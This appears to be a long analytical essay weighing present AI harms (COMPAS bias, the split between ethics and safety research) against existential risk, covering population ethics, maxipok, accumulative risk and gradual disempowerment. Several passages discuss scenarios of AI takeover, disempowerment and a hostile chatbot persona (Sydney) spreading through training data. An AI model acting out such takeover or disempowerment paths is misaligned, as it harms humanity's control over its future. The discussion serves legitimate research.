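*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes how predictive a high score looks but has little effect on the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

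A deeper problem is that both sides used arrests to measure crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that accurately predicts arrests is partly predicting what the police will do. The difference in arrest rates, which Northpointe used to explain the disparity, would then be part of the unfairness. From their own analysis of the data, they report that race causes higher scores and that common prediction models increase the bias already in the records. They conclude that making a model fairer need not make it worse at predicting what courts care about. That is plausible, but nobody can test it directly without a record of the crimes that police miss. ProPublica's error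 rates have the same problem, because they count anyone without a new arrest as not having reoffended.

### The institution around the machine

ProPublica's reporting on COMPAS describes failures by the people who bought and used the software, as well as faults in its formula. New York State began using COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. It did not publish a full evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not examine race. Wisconsin used the scores at every step of its prison system without having completed a study of whether they worked there. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing.

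Brennan was testifying in the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. After Brennan's testimony, the judge reduced the sentence by six months, to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

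Zilly got those six months taken off because a public defender appealed and called the program's creator as a witness. Few defendants had such a chance, and their lawyers usually saw the score but not the calculation, which Northpointe kept secret as its property. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that sentencing him using a secret formula denied him due process. In July 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence but required warnings about the tool's limits in future cases.

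For people who put present harms first, a better formula is only part of the solution. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that courts should allow risk scores only if both sides can see all the data behind them. Courts could also abolish the scores, but that would return the decision to judges, who have their own biases. Virginia used a risk tool to find nonviolent offenders who did not need to go to prison, and in 2014 its judges sent nearly half of such defendants to alternatives to prison. The same program can therefore reduce harm or cause it, depending on how a court uses the score.

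### When a recoverable harm is final for someone

Bostrom admitted in his 2002 paper that a disaster humanity can endure may still be terminal for individuals and persecuted ethnic groups. A drone attack could destroy a minority's prospects while leaving humanity's nearly intact. A prisoner who serves extra months because of a mistaken risk score loses far less, but that loss is also irreversible.

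The COMPAS dispute also shows a problem with Bostrom's account of trial and error. He expected societies to learn from disasters they survive, but that requires someone with the power to change things to notice the error and care about it. Judges and prison officials do not serve the extra months in prison that a wrong score can lead to, and until ProPublica's study few people had looked for racial differences in the scores. In 2013 two researchers reviewed 19 American risk tools and found little research on whether the tools were racially biased. A harm is recoverable if people could put it right, but the victims may wait years for anyone to try.

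### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Crawford's charge of distraction is a claim about cause and effect. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) calls it misplaced, arguing that people who learn about one danger become more alert to similar ones. Either effect is possible, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested which occurs among the public.

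"Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The plans for the experiments were registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

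This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that one fear drives out the other in readers' minds. It doesn't show what happens to funding, laws or careers. Readers can worry about both problems, but a foundation can spend a given million dollars only once, a legislature has time for only a few bills, and a student can write only one thesis. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to ten years of conferences and grants. Even a clear case of spending on extinction risk would not prove crowding out, because the donor might never have given the money to a civil-rights group.

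*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety, defined fairly narrowly, rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 a year but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

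Ethics research therefore kept growing, and safety research did not replace it on any large scale. But at the general machine-learning and language conferences, the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025, and ethics might have grown faster everywhere if safety had not been competing for the same students. The growth in safety research did not come mainly from work on catastrophes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers had AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main subject.

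Company policies show more clearly which harms count. Silva and Oduro note that AI developers' safety frameworks commonly set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, beyond which the company must act. Most frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. This doesn't show that the other companies would have included discrimination if nobody had talked about extinction.

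### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers only on safety and 2,959 only on ethics. Another 609 used terms from both.

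They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of randomly chosen pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, compared with 86.4% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration would appear in the network whatever the authors studied. The abstract also attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, although the result concerns authors. In the same data, 51% of the repeat authors were classed as "mixed" because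 their papers had used terms from both fields. Some of them may have used only a single term from one of the fields, but a share that large does not suggest that the fields are isolated from each other.

Two fields can also be separate without competing. Chemists and historians seldom write papers together, but neither group takes the other's money. The study does make it easier to see how each side could misjudge the other. It describes ethics researchers' complaint that attention to speculative risks postpones justice for people harmed now, and safety researchers' complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into instructions for building a system.

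### The ideological critique and the replies to it

Some critics think the neglect of present harms follows from the beliefs behind AI safety. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, wrote "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) with Torres, who in 2015 had been trying to improve Bostrom's definition of existential risk. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these overlapping movements continue the tradition of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and adopted its ideas about ranking people by intelligence. They also argued that by promising a technological paradise and warning of an apocalypse, the movements encourage people to build superintelligence as well as to fear it.

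Silva and Oduro use this history to explain their counts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. In their view, AI safety protects this man, so it calls harm to him a catastrophe and harm to Black people "bias".

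That result is partly due to the definitions, which normally classified papers on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of field. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The study used only abstracts, so it will have missed some discussions of race, but probably too few to change the overall result.

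*Whose Safety?* quotes two replies to the critique. Tegmark said that if everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter. Hinton, asked about risks that Gebru had raised, said he considered the replacement of humans a more serious threat than discrimination. Both replies compare the size of the harms, but neither explains why a field with thousands of researchers could not study both. The futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Effective altruists can add that their movement has spent large sums on preventing malaria in Africa, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to Black lives.

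The historical charge has some support in Bostrom's work. His 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity declined. He played the danger down, because measured intelligence had been rising and evolution would be too slow to matter. An old eugenic worry was still part of the subject, but it has no role in his argument about superintelligence, which someone could accept without having heard of transhumanism. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of regression, and ProPublica used a form of regression to show that race predicted COMPAS scores.

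The critics' best evidence, which does not depend on anyone's ancestry, comes from papers Silva and Oduro found on toxic-language filters and the training that aligns language models. These papers showed that the safeguards harm some of the people they are supposed to protect, especially speakers of African American English. Although researchers had built the safeguards to make AI safer, the papers documenting the harm appeared as work on ethics.

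## Whether losing the future outweighs every recoverable harm

People who prioritize present harms could agree with Bostrom on every fact about AI and still choose different work, because they may value future lives differently. His most cautious estimate is that extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people now alive. If all those lives count fully, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than correcting every biased program used in courts.

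Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, compare work on the far future with giving out bed nets against malaria, which they treat as roughly the most that money can achieve in the near future. Suppose 5,000 dollars' worth of nets saves one life, so a million dollars saves 200. Spending the million on preventing extinction would do as much good if it lowered the probability of extinction by

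200 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^-14,

or one chance in 50 trillion. The bar is this low only if lives not yet begun count, if their value adds up, and if people should multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers.

### Whether people who may never exist count

Many people think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. A couple who decide against having children have not harmed the children they might have had. On this view, extinction would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody and so would add nothing to the loss.

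The usual reply starts from a couple who know that any child they conceive this month would live briefly and in agony. Nearly everyone thinks they have a reason to wait, although this child does not exist either. If a possible child's misery counts against creating it, a possible child's happiness should presumably count in favour. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, but this has the uncomfortable implication that any future with some miserable lives in it would be worse than a future with no people, setting aside the harm of the deaths involved in extinction.

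Ordinary opinion is divided on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 183 Americans this question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Partial doubt makes little difference to Bostrom's calculation, however. If a future life has only a millionth of the weight of a present one, 10^16 future lives still count for as much as ten billion present ones. Rejecting his conclusion on this ground requires giving future lives almost no weight.

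### Whether the value of lives adds up

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that the importance of extinction also depends on whether each further period of human flourishing adds less value than the one before. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example that suggests it does. In the example, a hundred billion people live in freedom and peace, all wonderfully happy, on an Earth whose nature has recovered. MacAskill and Assadi's intuition is that no better future, however large, would justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of the better one and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If value simply added up, a future 10,000 times as good would justify the gamble, since a 0.1% chance of it would be worth ten times as much as the certain one.

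One way to respect the intuition is to put an upper limit on total value, so that extra happiness matters less and less as the total approaches the limit. But the importance of saving humanity would then depend on how many happy beings had lived in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems irrelevant.

A limit on good also looks strange without a limit on bad, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the wonderful Earth is already close to the upper limit on good while suffering has no limit, even a tiny chance that someone would fill those systems with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. The best policy might then be to let humanity die out. People who set a limit to avoid Bostrom's huge numbers may therefore end up with a worse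 problem.

### Whether to multiply tiny chances by huge numbers

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16. The gamble saves ten million people on average, so a donor who maximises the expected number of lives saved would take it. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such bets "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that maximising expected value is the wrong rule.

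Ignoring small chances has problems too. A government that dismissed every one-in-a-million risk would dismiss all of a million separate risks of that size, even though at least one of them would probably happen. The chances are small partly because the calculation covers only one donor. If extinction this century has a probability of 10 to 20%, as typical estimates of Bostrom's time suggested, all governments acting together might lower it by whole percentage points, and caring about a reduction that large isn't fanatical. This argument is a good defence of a large public effort, but it gives much less support to a particular donor's claim to have lowered the risk by one part in a trillion, which nobody can check.

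### Reasons that do not depend on future numbers

*The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity* (Baum, 2015) argues that people can do a great deal to prevent global catastrophes without appealing to the interests of people who will live thousands or millions of years from now. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive today, lowering its chance by one in a thousand saves eight million lives on average. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* holds that standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for smaller risks, supports spending more on catastrophic ones.

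Other reasons concern what extinction would end. Nations, cultures and families would disappear, art and science would stop, and projects handed down for generations would remain unfinished. Someone who gives no weight to possible people can still care about these losses, and only extinction causes all of them at once.

These are strong reasons to prevent extinction, but they do not make preventing it more important than everything else. If only present lives count, a pandemic that killed half of humanity would be half as bad as one that killed everyone. Whether humanity could recover from a disaster would then matter much less than Bostrom thought.

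### Open Philanthropy's wider category

Some people who accepted the importance of the far future also divided harms differently. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) set out the view of Open Philanthropy, a foundation then closely tied to the charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy called its subject "global catastrophic risks", by which it meant anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Most writers use the phrase for very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover.

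The report discussed Bostrom's argument about losing control of a superintelligence in most detail and recommended his book, with Urban's posts as a shorter introduction. But it gave nearly as much weight to the risk that people would use AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on such dangers. Dario Amodei, then one of the foundation's scientific advisers, suggested that one country's expected advances in AI could upset nuclear deterrence, and that this was one of the most serious and least studied risks. A war that began this way might leave many survivors, so anyone who worried only about extinction would rank it low.

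Open Philanthropy presented the report as a "shallow overview" and listed its doubts, including whether advanced AI would act as an agent. It concluded that extreme uncertainty, a plausible danger and very high stakes favoured preparing. This is the insurance argument of the January open letter, applied to a wider range of disasters.

### Whether a disaster with survivors could cost the future

Beckstead, who worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, defended focusing on this wider category in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He assumed for the sake of argument that the far future matters overwhelmingly, then asked whether people should therefore work almost entirely on preventing outright extinction, as he thought MIRI and many effective altruists believed.

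Beckstead's answer depends on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the probability that civilisation never fully recovers from it. For nearly every danger except AI, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He gave no figures, but invented ones show the reasoning. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 0.5%, and the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions but leaves survivors is 10%. If civilisation fails to recover fully from one in twenty such disasters, the chance of losing humanity's future this way is also 0.5%. The two kinds of disaster would then deserve about the same attention, even though survivors usually recover.

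Nobody knows whether one in twenty is roughly right, because nobody knows why modern progress happened. Historians Beckstead consulted disagreed. David Christian thought some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable for a species that passes knowledge between generations, and observed that parts of the world with little contact had developed along similar lines. If he is right, survivors would probably industrialise again. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would have built computers or discovered antibiotics. On that view, a disaster that destroyed the main centres of science could end that culture for good.

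There are few comparable cases in history. Each world war killed at most about 4% of the world's population, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 5%. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before rapid progress began, so it could not have interrupted that progress. Beckstead compared humanity to someone growing a redwood from a sapling while knowing almost nothing about trees. That person could not be sure that cutting off 40% of the branches would leave the tree's eventual height unchanged.

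A reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped the survivors, because labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the world may now work differently, so the plague is weak evidence of what a similar disaster would do today. That is fair, but it also removes the best evidence on either side. Rust's other example, the First World War, supports Beckstead more. The war was much less severe than the disasters Beckstead had in mind, yet it arguably helped cause both the influenza pandemic and the Second World War, which suggests that one disaster can make the next more likely.

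A long interruption could be dangerous. Weapons might survive the collapse of the institutions that control them. A dictatorship might take over during the confusion and later use new technology to make itself permanent. A violent and poorly governed world might also build superintelligence with less care than existing societies would take. Some people told Beckstead that a disaster could also help, by warning humanity or giving it more time to prepare for dangerous technology. He thought such warnings were usually too specific to help with other risks, since people did not learn how to handle nuclear weapons from the 1918 influenza.

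Later work has produced estimates of recovery, but these are judgements about something that has never happened, and nobody has been able to test them. In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about one in 1,000. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war is 5%, which is again an invented number, Ord's estimate implies that humanity would lose its long-term prospects in one such war out of 50. That is more hopeful than the one in twenty used above.

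Beckstead made an exception for AI, where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman added in a comment that an AI could end humanity without ending technological civilisation, so the size of the loss would depend on how much the machines' civilisation was worth.

### When survival could be the worse outcome

Most of these arguments assume that a future with people in it would be good. Althaus and Gloor objected in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016, revised 2019) that survival could bring far more suffering than there has ever been. They called this danger a suffering risk, and thought Bostrom's definition of existential risk wrongly grouped such futures with extinction, which many people would consider much less bad.

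A future can count as a success on Bostrom's terms even if it contains a suffering catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones. Only one being in ten billion suffers, so humanity has achieved nearly all its potential, but there are still more than a million billion times as many miserable beings as there are people now alive.

Some writers compared preventing extinction to buying a lottery ticket that could win either a wonderful future or a terrible one. Whether to buy depends on the odds and on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. If the future will contain a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering, someone who thinks ten units of happiness outweigh one of suffering should want humanity to survive. Someone who thinks it takes a thousand should not, unless there are other reasons, such as the harm extinction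 would do to people now alive.

Althaus and Gloor accepted that the average future would probably contain more happiness than suffering. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the ratio at a million to one, but Althaus and Gloor considered that far too optimistic. People have used technology to build factory farms as well as hospitals. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of simulated minds for research or labour. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering because the other side cared about it.

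They argued that such outcomes are more likely than they seem because there are so many ways for one to happen. They acknowledged that the same is true of happy accidents, since an indifferent AI might also create contented workers. Their argument therefore depends on a further reason to fear the bad accidents more, such as the view that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

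In practice, Althaus and Gloor recommended cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction. Work on AI safety might reduce both dangers, but Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, warns that a measure against one risk may increase another. Althaus and Gloor gave the example of disaster shelters, which could help humanity survive but might also let it rebuild with worse values and a more dangerous arms race.

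### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit thought that the last deaths in an extinction matter most, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert and colleagues tested this expectation with a version of his comparison. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

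The researchers randomly gave some participants a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, they said that any survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

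| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every change raised the share, although the increase for sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results from the reminder only partly support this, because half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still gave the other answer after reading it.

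Telling participants that the future would be wonderful changed far more minds, but it also meant they no longer had to judge whether the survivors would recover or whether their descendants would be happy. Parfit's conclusion depends on both. In a separate study by the same researchers, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one considered extinction worse. Some of the disagreement with Parfit may therefore be about what the future will be like rather than how much it matters.

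Of the people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% agreed with Parfit even in the basic version of the question. That figure is rough, because only 28 of them answered that version and the researchers had recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related groups. The gap between them and everyone else is still too large to be due to chance.

More recent surveys show that people can care about extinction without putting it first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this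 century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to come first. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. They spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some Americans to multiply a disaster's probability by its harm. Most could do it correctly afterwards, but they ranked extinction no higher than people without the training.

The result does not show that people reject the value of future lives. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, so present lives alone could make preventing extinction one of the highest priorities if governments could reduce the risk cheaply enough. People may doubt that governments can do this, or think society owes more to those already in need. None of this settles whether they are right, but a government that spent as Bostrom's calculation suggests would be acting on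 a view of value that most of its citizens do not hold.

### How a high risk can lower the value of reducing it

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the risk is high have little reason to expect humanity to last the whole billion years in Bostrom's sum. He begins with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

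v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% in each century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer. The next table shows the effect of halving the risk in this century while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged.

| Risk in each century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 4.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
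| 2% | 49 centuries | 49.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |

Halving a large risk is worth no more than halving a small one. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much when it starts at 2% as when it starts at 20%, because a safer world has a longer expected future.

In Bostrom's example, cutting existential risk by 10^-8 saves 100 million lives because ten million centuries lie ahead, with a billion lives in each. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one secures about five centuries of life on average, counting this one, and the same cut saves only 50 lives.

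Thorstad tried several changes to the model. Even if the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century. The future regains its enormous value only if the danger is temporary. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

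If humanity faces a 20% existential risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, then by Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of life. (His text gives 160, but in his table that figure is for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls to a tenth of one century. Thorstad doubts that humanity will become so much safer so soon. The technologies that make the present dangerous will probably become more powerful, and although some writers hope humanity will grow wiser, they do not explain how.

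He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, because he thinks the question is too large to settle in one paper. For people worried about AI, this is the most important possibility. *Charting the precipice* describes their view that an aligned AI would probably deal with the other existential threats and help civilisation spread beyond Earth, where no single disaster could destroy it. Even modest confidence in this makes the estimated value of reducing risk very large again. If there is a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries lead to ten million safe ones, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600 centuries. But this calculation, like Bostrom's, multiplies a small probability by a huge number, so it is open to the same objection.

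### Futures between catastrophe and success

An AI that made humanity safe for millions of years could also lock in how people lived during that time. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives little guidance on this, because it treats every future without a catastrophe as good enough. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* describes the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how well things go if it does. If the chance is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what the best one could, the future is worth 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling what a surviving civilisation achieves would raise it to 16%.

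Maxipok would still be a good guide if all likely futures were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they are. They argue that a surviving civilisation would not necessarily keep improving, because a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could choose not to learn it to avoid being persuaded.

A different defence of maxipok holds that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use. A civilisation that missed it would then achieve almost nothing by comparison, however pleasant it seemed. But several groups might divide the resources. If a group that knew the best use controlled 30% and the others wasted their share, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising that group's share to 31% would be an enormous gain, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

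Defenders of maxipok can also argue that only extinction has lasting effects, since dictatorships and cultures eventually disappear. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. The defence would also be awkward for people worried about AI. If only the end of civilisation mattered, aligning AI would lose much of its priority, because a superintelligence that killed everyone might continue the civilisation humans had started.

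One reader of *Against Maxipok* thought most lasting mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, maxipok already covers most of what MacAskill and Assadi want to prevent. But few of Urban's readers would recognise this use of "catastrophe", which would include a free, prosperous civilisation where everyone was happy if one more than ten times better had been possible.

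*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. MacAskill and Assadi's examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the institutions that govern the arrival of advanced AI. They also think that if today's most powerful countries stopped being democracies, the effects could be permanent. Such a change would seriously harm people now alive as well.

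## Whether an AI catastrophe would be sudden and final

In Bostrom's argument, people can correct what goes wrong only until a machine gains a decisive advantage. In 2014, that made it easy to distinguish recoverable harm from unrecoverable harm. If humanity could instead lose its prospects in stages, a lost job or a biased program might be an early part of an existential catastrophe, and people who prioritize present harms would be working on the same problem as those who fear extinction.

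### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as in the paperclip story. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions add up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger can be fairly modest because the earlier disruptions have already done most of the damage.

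She quotes Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he used "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". Slow losses also fit badly with the definition he and Cotton-Barratt had proposed, which requires one event to destroy a large fraction of the future's expected value. Suppose that ten setbacks each reduce the future's remaining value by 10%. Together they destroy about 65% of its original value (1 − 0.9^10), but no single setback comes near the 50% threshold that Greaves considered reasonable.

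Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040 to show how present harms might add up. Fakes and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and people no longer know what to believe. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack national infrastructure. Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation survives this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

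A blackout on that scale would be terrible in any society, so the scenario depends on the earlier harms having destroyed the means of recovery. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country recovers from a long blackout if people believe official advice, the banks keep working, or its neighbours send help. In good times each of these fails one time in ten, so all three fail in one blackout in a thousand. If years of smaller harms raise each failure rate to one in two, all three fail in one blackout in eight, making the same shock 125 times as likely to be final. These figures treat the failures as independent, but Kasirzadeh expects one failure to set off others, in which case all three would fail together more often.

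She concludes that researchers should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects, although she does not claim that every social harm could threaten civilisation. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear materials, and many smaller bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they find.

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads fast, but most of the world recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines. Her scenario also leaves open Beckstead's question of whether the survivors would rebuild. It has no superintelligence to stop them, so the case for calling the collapse permanent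 is weaker than for an AI takeover.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes her account more realistic, and she calls for simulations and better monitoring. That research plan is reasonable, but until someone carries it out, her account remains hypothetical. She sees no inherent reason to think her scenario less plausible than a sudden takeover, and she gives no probability for either.

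### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss that might involve no disaster until very late. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Voters and customers influence institutions on purpose. Workers, soldiers and taxpayers also influence them by being necessary, since institutions have to keep the people they depend on alive and reasonably willing. Nobody has seen how institutions behave when they can do without people.

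American consumers account for about 70% of spending in their economy, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms grow coffee and build houses because people have money to buy them, which most people earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Wages might rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. People could live well for years on investments or state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

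States could also come to depend less on their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them, and taxes on AI companies might have the same effect. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or join a revolt, but automated forces could remove that check on his power.

The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems wrote and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need living followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney, and users posted their conversations with it. Later models trained on those posts, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines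 of prompting.

In this account, as in Pueyo's story of competing firms, no machine has to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its developers' intentions would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, gives gradual loss of control its own category. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

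The idea of a gradual catastrophe had some precedent in the existential-risk view. One of the slow "whimpers" on Bostrom's 2002 list was a future in which evolution wears away humanity's core values. He noted that this might take a long time, but that choices made soon could determine whether it happened.

### Why the whole could be harder to reverse than its parts

Each step towards disempowerment looks reversible but can be hard to undo. A company that has replaced its accountants with AI can hire accountants again, but it will then have higher costs than its rivals. A ministry can take back decisions that it has handed to a program, but a country that restricts AI may fall behind countries that do not. Skills also disappear. If students expect machines to do the accounts, few will train as accountants, and after twenty years the company may find nobody to hire.

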